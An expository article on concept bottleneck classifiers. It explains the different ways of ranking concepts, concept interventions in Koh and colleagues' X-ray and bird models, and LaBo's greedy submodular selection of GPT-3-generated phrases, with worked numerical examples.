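# Interpreting deep classifiers through ranked human-interpretable concepts

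## Concept bottlenecks and what it means to rank concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first computes a number for each named property on a fixed list, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked bill". It then predicts the species from those numbers alone. The properties are the model's concepts, and the numbers are the bottleneck, because anything in the photograph that affects the prediction has to pass through them. An ordinary deep network predicts the species from the pixels without this intermediate step, using millions of parameters that nobody can understand by inspecting them.

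People usually explain a prediction from such a model with a short list of concepts, the most important first. But "most important" has several meanings, and lists based on different meanings can differ for the same photograph.

### From input to concept scores to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and wrote it as f(g(x)). The function g maps the input x to concept scores, one number per concept, and f maps those scores to the prediction. They trace the idea to face and animal recognition systems of 2009, which end-to-end networks soon overtook in accuracy.

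The backbone is the deep network inside g that turns the raw input into numerical features. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes three stages: image to features, features to concepts, and concepts to class. Each concept's score there is a weighted sum of the features. The last stage, f, is the head, which produces a score for every class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the head for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and a single linear layer for birds. The linear layer has since become by far the most popular head, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models.

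The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that researchers still use as a test bed. Koh and colleagues used 112 of its yes-or-no attributes as concepts, covering features such as wing colour and beak shape. They set each attribute by majority vote within a species because the original annotations were noisy. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". The labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so even a crow whose wings are out of view gets that label.

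Labels of this kind take a lot of human work, and many recent models avoid them with CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training pushed the two outputs for a true pair towards each other and the outputs for false pairs apart. To score "yellow belly" for a photograph, a designer runs the phrase through the text encoder and the photograph through the image encoder and measures how closely the two resulting vectors align. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which builds a bottleneck this way, has the formula

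score of concept j = ⟨CLIP_img(image), CLIP_text(concept j)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

Such a score measures similarity, not the probability that the bird has a yellow belly. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that matching pairs of image and text have higher similarities than non-matching pairs, but still far below 1. Scores are therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, so designers rescale them. *CHOQOLATE* maps each concept's scores onto the range from 0 to 1, with endpoints set from the training data. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) subtracts the concept's average over the training set and divides by its standard deviation. A score of −1 then means one standard deviation below average, which does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Knab and colleagues raise a related complaint that in many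 models a score of zero can mean weak evidence, a definite no or no information at all.

### Why not a heatmap or a probe?

The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its effect on a class score. In the convention described in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), red pixels raise the score and blue pixels lower it. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A red patch on a bird's belly might reflect its colour, its texture or its outline. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, add that people rarely understand images in terms of pixels. Doctors reading a scan for cancer, for example, look at whether tissue is rugged, irregular or elongated.

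Researchers can also look for concepts in a network after training it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys the methods. To find a concept activation vector for "stripes", researchers feed the network pictures with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to separate the resulting internal activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then shift the activations slightly along that direction to see whether "zebra" becomes more probable. Probing also trains a classifier on the activations, but only tests whether they contain enough information to predict the concept. Lee and colleagues note that the network may not use this information. The information may also be hard to find. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard bird network, the probes got 9.3% of concept labels wrong on average, compared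 with 3.1% to 3.4% for their bottleneck models.

In a concept bottleneck model, the classifier head receives only the concept scores, so it must compute its predictions from them. However, a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

### Contributions and interactions

A linear head computes the score of a class by multiplying each concept score by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant:

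class score = constant + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

Each product is that concept's contribution to the class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a formula like this is interpretable because its inputs are anchored in something observable, each term has a sign and a size, and the terms are added without interacting, so a reader can consider each one separately.

The three models in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) share a now-common template: a frozen CLIP backbone, a concept layer, standardised scores and a linear head. One model correctly labelled a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. After the researchers blanked out random pixels, the leading concept's standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Its weight stayed the same, so its contribution shrank by the same proportion, and the prediction changed to American egret.

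The third of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's reasons fails when concepts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Take a head that multiplies two scores, 2 and 1, for an output of 2. Setting either score to zero removes the whole output, so each concept on its own seems to be worth 2, yet removing both also costs only 2. No pair of numbers gets all three removals right. Ancona and colleagues proved the general point for a family of five common attribution methods: a concept's number can match the effect of removal, for every possible subset, only if the model behaves linearly. (They worked with input features such as pixels, but the argument carries over to concept scores.)

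### Four orderings under one name

The simplest ranking sorts concepts by their weight for a class, so it describes the class in general and is the same for every photograph. Sorting by contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the concept's score in a photograph, gives a ranking specific to that photograph. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights of a linear model its global attribution and the products its local attribution. Ancona and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, so readers can't rely on the terms alone to tell which ranking is meant.

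Ranking inputs by weight, which shows what to change, can give the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, which shows how a particular total came about. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, a linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has a far larger weight, so any spare dollar should go there. But if the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

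A ranking of concepts by contribution can include a measure of how much the concepts leave unexplained. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose additive concept layer splits the score of each output word exactly into terms for known concepts, terms for unnamed concepts and a residual.

Concepts can also be ranked before there is any prediction to explain. Designers often build a concept set by adding one concept at a time, which produces an order of selection. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) fixes this order before training. Each step favours the concept that carries the most information about the class, minus a penalty for information that the chosen concepts already supply. Once "has wings" is in the set, "flight capable" drops down the order because it is redundant, even if it would separate the classes well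 by itself. The trained head can still give it a large weight, so the order of selection need not match the order of importance.

The last ordering ranks concepts by how much altering each one changes the output. One version sets a concept's score to zero, or corrects it by hand, and recomputes the prediction. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version that takes more compute, deleting a concept, retraining the whole model and recording how far its performance falls. The two versions can give very different results. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, zeroing one may ruin a prediction, while a retrained model uses the other instead. For a linear head without retraining, setting a score to zero changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution, so this ranking matches the ranking by contribution.

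Some studies also rank concepts by score alone. Zhang and colleagues do this when they report that the harshest image corruptions change the top concept in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model. This result describes what the concept layer detects. Even the highest-scoring concept has no effect on the prediction if its weight is zero.

### One prediction, worked through

Suppose a model uses four concepts to choose between species A and species B, the scores are standardised, and the constants are zero.

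| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Black cap | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hooked bill | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wing bars | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | 2.9 | | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The model predicts class A over class B, by 2.9 to 1.7. If we rank concepts by their contribution to A, "yellow belly" comes first, with 1.8 of the 2.9. But it also adds 1.8 to B, so the model would still have predicted A by 1.2 if the concept's score had been 0 or 5.

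Half of that lead comes from "hooked bill", the concept with the negative score. The bill looks less hooked than usual, and a hooked bill counts against A and for B, so the negative score raises A's total and lowers B's. If the score were +1 instead of −1, both species would total 2.1. Yet "hooked bill" ranks last by score, last by signed weight for A, and third by contribution to A, so a reader who saw only the top two concepts in any of these rankings would miss it.

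### Why A, and why A rather than B

The list of contributions to A answers "why A?", while the last column of the table answers "why A rather than B?". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, argue that the comparative question is more natural when a model has made or nearly made a mistake, and they rank concepts by their effect on the gap between two class scores.

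The comparison is preferable mathematically because adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and conclude that single class scores and their gradients "are meaningless on their own". In the example, subtracting B's weights from those of both species would change B's weights to zero and A's to 0, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.2. Every photograph would get the same probabilities as before, but the list for A would start with "hooked bill" and end with "yellow belly".

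The ordinary list describes the trained head's arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show which part of that arithmetic A and B share. The shared part has no effect on which of them scores higher.

Real networks show the same pattern. Visser and colleagues took a standard ImageNet classifier, extracted ten concepts for the class "beagle" from its activations and compared beagles with English foxhounds, a breed the network often confuses with them. One concept that ranked high for beagles in general mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds, and another that seemed to be evidence for beagles favoured the foxhound. Several strong concepts raised both breeds' scores, so their effects partly cancelled, as one would expect of evidence for hounds in general. More of the concepts favoured the beagle alone when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses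 with beagles less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top concepts in the comparative ranking changed the gap between the two classes' scores more than removing random concepts did. The comparative ranking improved most clearly on ordinary class-by-class importance for concepts that favoured the rival class. The method loses some information when it rebuilds the activations from the concepts, and Visser and colleagues advise trusting the order and signs of the importance scores more than their sizes.

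Heatmaps have the same problem. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, trained a network on CUB and selected photographs for which it gave the second most probable species a probability above 10%. Ordinary heatmaps for the top two species looked much alike, while comparative ones were almost complementary. On average, the second species had 29% of the probability shared between the two. Blurring everything except the regions that an ordinary heatmap marked in its favour raised this share to 46%, while doing the same with the comparative heatmap raised it to 76%.

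With 200 species, comparing one species with each of its rivals would produce 199 lists, more than most people want. The comparative heatmaps avoid this by subtracting an average over all the other classes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so close rivals count most. The same formula would work for concept contributions.

For a linear head, the full signed list of contributions to each class is the computation, and anyone can check it by adding them up. Readers see a shorter list. Two of the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues score 4,589 concepts for every ImageNet photograph, so a list of ten leaves out 4,579 terms, and only testing can show whether those terms are negligible or together decide the outcome. If the head is not additive, even the complete list may not show how the concepts combined. Checking the sum also can't show whether the score labelled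 "hooked bill" tracks the background foliage, or whether it carries hidden information about the species that the head has learned to use, which researchers call leakage. How much of the explanation is lost in these cases depends on how the model chooses, ranks and combines its concepts.

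## The first concept bottleneck models: knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues built two concept bottleneck models, one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and one to identify birds, and most later work starts from these. Unlike the systems of 2009, their method builds on end-to-end neural networks, and it works for almost any of them. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty whenever a unit's output differs from its concept's label. The two models differ in their heads and in what their concept labels describe, and both differences affect what a reader can learn from a ranked list of concepts.

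### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example has an input x, concept labels c and a correct answer y. Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concept scores and L_Y the penalty for a wrong final prediction, both summed over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the concept predictor g and the head f:

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y).
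- Sequential: g minimises L_C(g(x), c) first, and then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g frozen.
- Joint: g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The independent head learns from the true concept labels but receives g's estimates when the model is used. The sequential head learns from the estimates, so it can adapt to g's mistakes. If g often confuses two bill shapes, for example, the head can give those scores less weight. Joint training also adjusts the concept scores to suit the final task, which usually improves accuracy but can cause leakage.

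The number λ weights concept errors relative to errors in the final prediction. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network with names attached to its middle layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best final predictions while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

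### The two tasks and their errors

The X-ray data has 36,369 data points, each showing one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of arthritis severity, on a scale from 0 to 3 (Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest of the original five grades). Its ten concepts are findings that radiologists rely on to assign the grade: bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone, each in several parts of the knee. The data includes eight more findings, such as cysts, but the model's explanations can't include them. Koh and colleagues dropped them because each had the same value in at least 95% of the training examples.

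The bird model classifies birds into the 200 species in CUB. Annotators had recorded 312 attributes, and Koh and colleagues kept the 112 that were present in at least ten species.

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
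| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, in grades for the second column and in standard deviations for the third. Passing everything through ten concepts did not increase the error on the X-rays, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the loss, with an error of 19.9% compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

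The bird concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint model in 48.2%. A given wing colour occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor shortcut for predicting it. The protection was only partial, since the bottleneck models still got about 7% of concepts wrong.

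### A list of weights for birds, none for X-rays

The bird model's linear head gives each species 112 weights, one per concept, which can be sorted to rank the concepts. The X-ray model's head has three layers, so no single number connects "bone spur" to the grade. An analyst can raise the bone-spur score slightly and see how far the predicted grade moves, but the answer may be different for a patient with a narrower joint space, and a ranked list can't show that interaction.

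Koh and colleagues also tried a linear head on the X-rays. It predicted the grade about as well as the three-layer network, but improved less as they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. They found this surprising and did not explain it. Perhaps severity depends on combinations of findings that a weighted sum can't express, although they didn't test this. The two heads used the concepts differently despite similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a linear head's accuracy is weak evidence that its weights describe how the findings really combine.

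### What a majority vote does to a concept

Each CUB photograph has attribute labels from one crowdworker, who was not a bird expert. The worker also rated their certainty about each attribute on a four-point scale. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* explains that the lowest rating means the attribute was not observable. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. The majority vote removed such noise, but it also removed real differences within a species, such as between males and females or adults and young.

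Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) give the black tern as an example in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Most photographs of the species in CUB show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. After the vote, all of them are labeled "black underparts". A model trained on these labels tends to score a white-bellied tern as black underneath and then names the species correctly. If it scored the white belly accurately, it could get the species wrong. The concept has come to mean something like "resembles a species that usually has black underparts", but a reader who finds it at the top of a list would reasonably take it to describe the bird in the photograph.

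*SUB* (2025) tests this more directly with synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute has been swapped for another. Human annotators identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The best concept bottleneck model did so 45.7% of the time, worse than guessing, even though such models reach concept accuracies of up to 96.7% on ordinary CUB photographs. Some of the gap may come from a tendency to answer "absent". One model detected only 11.2% of the new attributes but correctly marked the old ones absent 91.6% of the time. Still, we would expect these results if the models infer many attributes from the overall look of a species.

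The X-ray labels describe individual knees, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings, but the labels have a smaller version of the same problem. Radiologists assessed most of the findings only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the data records a zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can mean that no radiologist checked for one.

### Correcting concepts by hand

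Users of a concept bottleneck model can correct the concepts it predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite the model's score for bone spurs and recompute the grade. This correction, called an intervention, changes a number inside the model. It doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real bone spur.

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by looking up the true values in the data. For the X-rays, they corrected each concept alone on a separate validation set and measured how much the grades improved. They then ranked the concepts by this improvement and corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting the first two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

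Correcting concepts was less direct in the bird model. In the sequential and joint versions, the head receives each concept's logit, the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present. A logit is 0 when the probability is 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so there is no "true" logit to copy in. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, because a person who looks at a wing can judge them all at once. They corrected these groups in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups.

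The training scheme also affected how well correction worked. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, as one would expect, since its head had learned from true concept labels. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. The head had evidently come to depend on scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

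The gains on birds look less impressive because the simulated expert's corrections come from the majority-vote labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. Each correction therefore reveals part of the species' fixed set of labels, and Shin and colleagues found that correcting all the concepts brought the species error to zero. When they trained on the original labels for each photograph instead, corrections in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with 22 concepts labelled image by image, about 29% error remained after all the concepts were corrected.

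Shin and colleagues also found a problem with the common practice, which Koh and colleagues followed, of "correcting" a concept to zero when the body part it describes is out of view. In the training labels, a black tern has black wings whether or not they are visible. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on only those photographs for which the model had every concept right. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

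### Choosing which concept to correct

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the fixed order with a method called CooP (short for Cooperative Prediction), which picks the next concept separately for each image and updates the prediction after every answer. CooP gives each remaining concept the score

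α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

and asks about the concept with the highest total. Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, which peaks when "present" and "absent" are equally likely. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class once the concept's value is known. The designer sets the costs. For chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues charged 1 for a finding that is very easy to label, 3 for a moderately difficult one and 10 for a very difficult one. They tuned the three weights on validation data.

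They tested CooP on CUB, on the knee X-rays and on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. With five questions per image, it clearly beat a fixed order on all three. The paper reports the size of the gain inconsistently, as 5–10% over competitive baselines in the abstract and 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section. On CUB, uncertainty alone and influence alone both beat the fixed order, and combining them worked better than either.

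One example shows why CooP has an advantage. For a photograph of a bird with closed wings and its tail in shadow, the fixed order started with questions about features the model could already identify, such as bill shape and wing colour. CooP chose questions about the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings, which were hard to see.

Shin and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. To halve the species error on CUB, they had to correct 43 concepts in random order but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. Another of the six methods is close to the rankings that people use as explanations. It ranks concepts by multiplying each concept's score by the gradient of each class output, taking absolute values and adding them up over the classes. For a linear head the gradient is the weight, so this sum is the total size of the concept's contributions.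 When each correction covered a whole group of attributes, this method did no better than random order, while starting with the most uncertain concepts still did better. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group discards useful information, which may partly explain the failure.

Correcting concepts in a fixed order can still work well. *TRACE* (2026), a bottleneck model that uses successive 3D scans to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment, ranks concepts by the measured gain from correcting each one, much as Koh and colleagues did for knees. Roughly the first five corrections brought most of the improvement. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports near-perfect accuracy after three corrections in its preset order on a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes.

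### Why the top contributor may not be worth correcting

An intervention sets a concept's score to its true value, not to zero, so in a linear head the class score changes by

weight × (true value − predicted score).

Replacing a concept's predicted value with its true value changes nothing if the prediction was already right, however much the concept contributed. If the model missed the concept entirely, the correction may produce a large change even though the concept had contributed nothing. The true value is unknown until someone provides it, but the predicted probability p indicates the likely size of the error. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the expected gap between truth and prediction is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

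Take three concepts in a head that receives probabilities:

| Concept | Probability | Weight | Contribution | Expected size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.98 | 3.0 | 2.94 | 0.12 |
| White under the tail | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wing bars | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Checking "yellow belly" is the least useful, even though it contributes far more to the class score than the other two concepts combined, because the model is almost certainly right about it. "Wing bars" contributes least, but if the bird does have them, correcting that concept's value adds 1.8 to the class score. Even a large correction helps only if it changes the scores of competing species by different amounts.

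The mismatch is more extreme when the head receives logits, as in the sequential and joint bird models. A concept with a probability of exactly 50% has a logit of 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever its weight. Ranking concepts by size of contribution would therefore put it last, even though it would be the first to be corrected in order of uncertainty.

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, tested a version of this argument on misclassified images from three datasets. They ranked concepts either by the size of their weights alone or by weight multiplied by the likely error in the score. The second ranking needed fewer corrections to reach the right class. However, their method requires knowing the correct class, because it guesses each concept's true value from the sign of its weight for that class. It can help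 explain a model's failure afterwards, but a user who doesn't yet know the species can't apply it.

CooP avoids that requirement, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Receive Help* that a question expected to change the probability of the predicted class need not shift probability towards the correct one. Chauhan and colleagues had also tried using the correct answer to choose each question, which did noticeably better than CooP on all three datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model to imitate such an order on training images, where the correct answer is available, and simulated corrections throughout training. The learned order matched or beat CooP and ran up to about twice as fast. After many corrections, even asking this model's questions in random order worked better than using the correct answer to choose questions for a similar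 model with ordinary training. But the head receives a vector of 16 numbers for each concept instead of a single score, so it no longer has just one weight per concept to read. They also detected more leakage in this model than in the models they compared it with.

### When one correction changes other concepts

In the models of Koh and colleagues, correcting "black crown" doesn't change the score for "black throat", although birds with one often have the other. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) links concepts through a set of typical combinations, such as the concepts of an all-black bird. For each photograph, the model assigns a probability to every combination. When someone corrects a concept, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that agree with the correction, and updates the scores of the remaining concepts to match. After five corrections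 on CUB, in order of uncertainty, this model reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a standard model with yes-or-no concepts.

The head is still linear, so the contributions still add up. But correcting one concept now also changes the contributions of others, so that concept's own weight and score are not enough to calculate the full effect.

Park's experiments also suggest that no single order of correcting concepts is best in every case. For an earlier model that links concepts in a different way, accuracy on CUB after five corrections was 87.9% when Park corrected the most uncertain concepts first and 84.4% when Park chose each concept for the information it was expected to give about the species. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the second order was more accurate, at 78.7% compared with 71.4%.

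Most of these experiments assume that the person answering is always right. Park also reversed 20% of the answers on CUB at random. The new model's accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, was 93.7% when it allowed for mistakes by checking each answer against the others, and 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct.

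## Choosing which concepts to use: LaBo's greedy search

Koh and colleagues took their concepts from findings that radiologists had recorded and attributes that annotators had labelled. Most image collections have no such list, so designers have to find the concepts themselves. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose hundreds of phrases per class, then searched for a good subset. Their method, LaBo, picks the phrases one at a time, which produces an order of selection.

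### From sentences to candidate phrases

Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 five prompts per class, asking it to describe the class's general look, appearance, colour, pattern and shape. They collected 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents. They trained a smaller language model on 500 hand-split examples to cut the sentences into short phrases. For instance, a sentence about a brown hen with a white chest becomes "brown" and "white chest".

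A phrase that contains the class name would give away the answer. Yang and colleagues replaced the name with a general word, so that "leaves of the orange dahlia" became "leaves of the flower". They deleted phrases that contained all the words of a multi-word name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake. The filter works on spelling and misses some giveaways, such as "named after the city of barberton", which is one of the three highest-weighted phrases for the Barberton daisy.

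From the remaining candidates, LaBo chooses k phrases for each class, 50 by default. That makes 500 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 10,000 for the 200 species of CUB and 50,000 for ImageNet. CLIP scores each phrase against the image, and a linear head combines the scores. LaBo passes each class's weights through a softmax, so they are all positive and add up to one. This means a concept can't have a negative weight for a class, unlike in the earlier example, where "hooked bill" had a negative weight for species A.

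### The selection objective

Let S be the set of candidate phrases for one class and C the subset to keep. Yang and colleagues look for the C of size k that maximises

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c. The second runs over all candidates s in S and uses the similarity between each candidate and its closest match in C. α and β weight the two terms.

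D(c) measures discriminability, or how strongly the phrase points to a few classes. To compute it, Yang and colleagues average the phrase's CLIP score over the training images of each class and divide by the sum of these averages, which gives each class a share p. Then

D(c) = Σ p log p,

summed over all classes. This is the negative of the entropy. It equals 0 if one class has the whole share and −log N if N classes share equally, which is about −5.3 for 200 species.

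In practice, D(c) hardly varies, because CLIP's scores differ so little between classes. If a phrase has an average score of 0.25 for one class and 0.20 for each of nine others, D(c) is −2.3001, compared with −2.3026 for a phrase that scores the same for all ten. This is presumably why the tuned value of α is usually 10 million, while β is at most 15.

The second term measures coverage, so a set scores well on it if every candidate is similar to something in the set. The similarity φ of two phrases is the cosine between their CLIP text vectors. Mathematicians call this kind of term a facility location function, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

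### Why choosing one at a time works

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 phrases out of 500, too many to compare. LaBo uses a greedy search, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F the most.

This works because F has diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity. If A is a subset of B and v is a phrase outside both, then

F(A + v) − F(A) ≥ F(B + v) − F(B).

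A phrase adds the same amount of discriminability whenever the search selects it, but the coverage it adds can only shrink as the set grows, because a larger set already contains closer matches for the other candidates.

Suppose the best possible set of k phrases has the value F*, and the search has reached a set A. Adding all k of those phrases to A would raise its value to at least F*. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the remaining gap, F* − F(A), so at least one of them closes 1/k or more of it. The greedy search picks the phrase with the largest gain, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy set reaches at least 63% of the best value. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses the same bound to select training data, credits it to a 1978 paper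 by Nemhauser and colleagues.

The proof also requires that adding a phrase never lowers F. Yang and colleagues state that this holds, but strictly it doesn't, because D(c) is never positive. Adding log N to every D(c) solves the problem without changing which set of k phrases is best, and the guarantee then applies to the adjusted function. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy, since a set with a high F may not give the most accurate classifier.

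### A near-duplicate passed over

Suppose GPT-3 has produced four phrases for a blackbird and we want to keep three. Assume that α and β are both 1 and that the discriminability values have already been adjusted to be positive. The two "yellow head" phrases have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Each has a similarity of 0.3 to "white wing patch" and 0.2 to "long black tail". The similarity between "white wing patch" and "long black tail" is 0.5.

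| Phrase | Discriminability | Gain, first pick | Gain, second pick | Gain, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright yellow head | 0.90 | **3.35** | – | – |
| Vivid yellow head | 0.85 | 3.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| White wing patch | 0.50 | 2.60 | **1.50** | – |
| Long black tail | 0.45 | 2.35 | 1.45 | **0.95** |

The search picks "bright yellow head" first, because its gain is slightly higher than its near-duplicate's. The duplicate's gain then falls from 3.30 to 0.90. It still gets 0.85 from discriminability, but only 0.05 from coverage, because "bright yellow head" already matches every candidate about as well. "White wing patch" gains 0.70 by covering itself, 0.30 by covering the tail better and 0.50 from discriminability. The search ends with one phrase each for head, wing and tail, whereas the three most discriminative phrases would have included both phrases about yellow heads.

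A phrase's position in this order reflects how much it added to the phrases picked before it. "Vivid yellow head" comes last even though it distinguishes the species better than two of the phrases ahead of it, and it would have come first if GPT-3 had never produced "bright yellow head". The order is also the same for every photograph, so "white wing patch" is second even when the wings are out of view. As in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, the order need not match the weights that the classification head learns later.

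The head can also use a phrase that was chosen for a different class. For CIFAR-10's horse class, the phrase with the second-highest weight is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about trucks.

How well the search avoids duplicates depends on the two weights. If α were 2 in the example, the search would pick "vivid yellow head" third instead of the tail. The tuned settings that Yang and colleagues list for ImageNet appear to set β to 0, in which case the search takes the most discriminative phrases even if they are near-duplicates.

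### Accuracy on 11 datasets

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 image collections, including birds, food, aircraft, textures, satellite photographs and skin lesions. They compared it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features without using concepts. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
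| LaBo | 63.35 | 68.10 | 72.08 | 76.19 | 79.11 | 85.72 |
| Linear probe | 51.69 | 65.13 | 72.33 | 77.38 | 81.53 | 87.38 |

LaBo was clearly ahead of the probe with one or two images per class, and slightly behind from four onwards. With so few images, the phrases supply knowledge that the probe lacks. On CIFAR-10, one image per class gave LaBo 91.1% and the probe 62.4%. On flowers, where GPT-3's phrases are largely non-visual, LaBo did worse than the probe even with one image. The probe is also a weak baseline when there are so few images. CLIP can classify images without any training images by matching them to the class names, and *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that it averages 69.7% on these datasets.

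To find out how much the selection rule contributes, Yang and colleagues replaced it with simpler ones:

| Rule for choosing phrases | One image per class | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average CLIP score for the class | 54.59 | 84.88 |
| Random choice among the class's phrases | 59.24 | 85.06 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 85.31 |
| Both terms | 63.03 | 85.71 |

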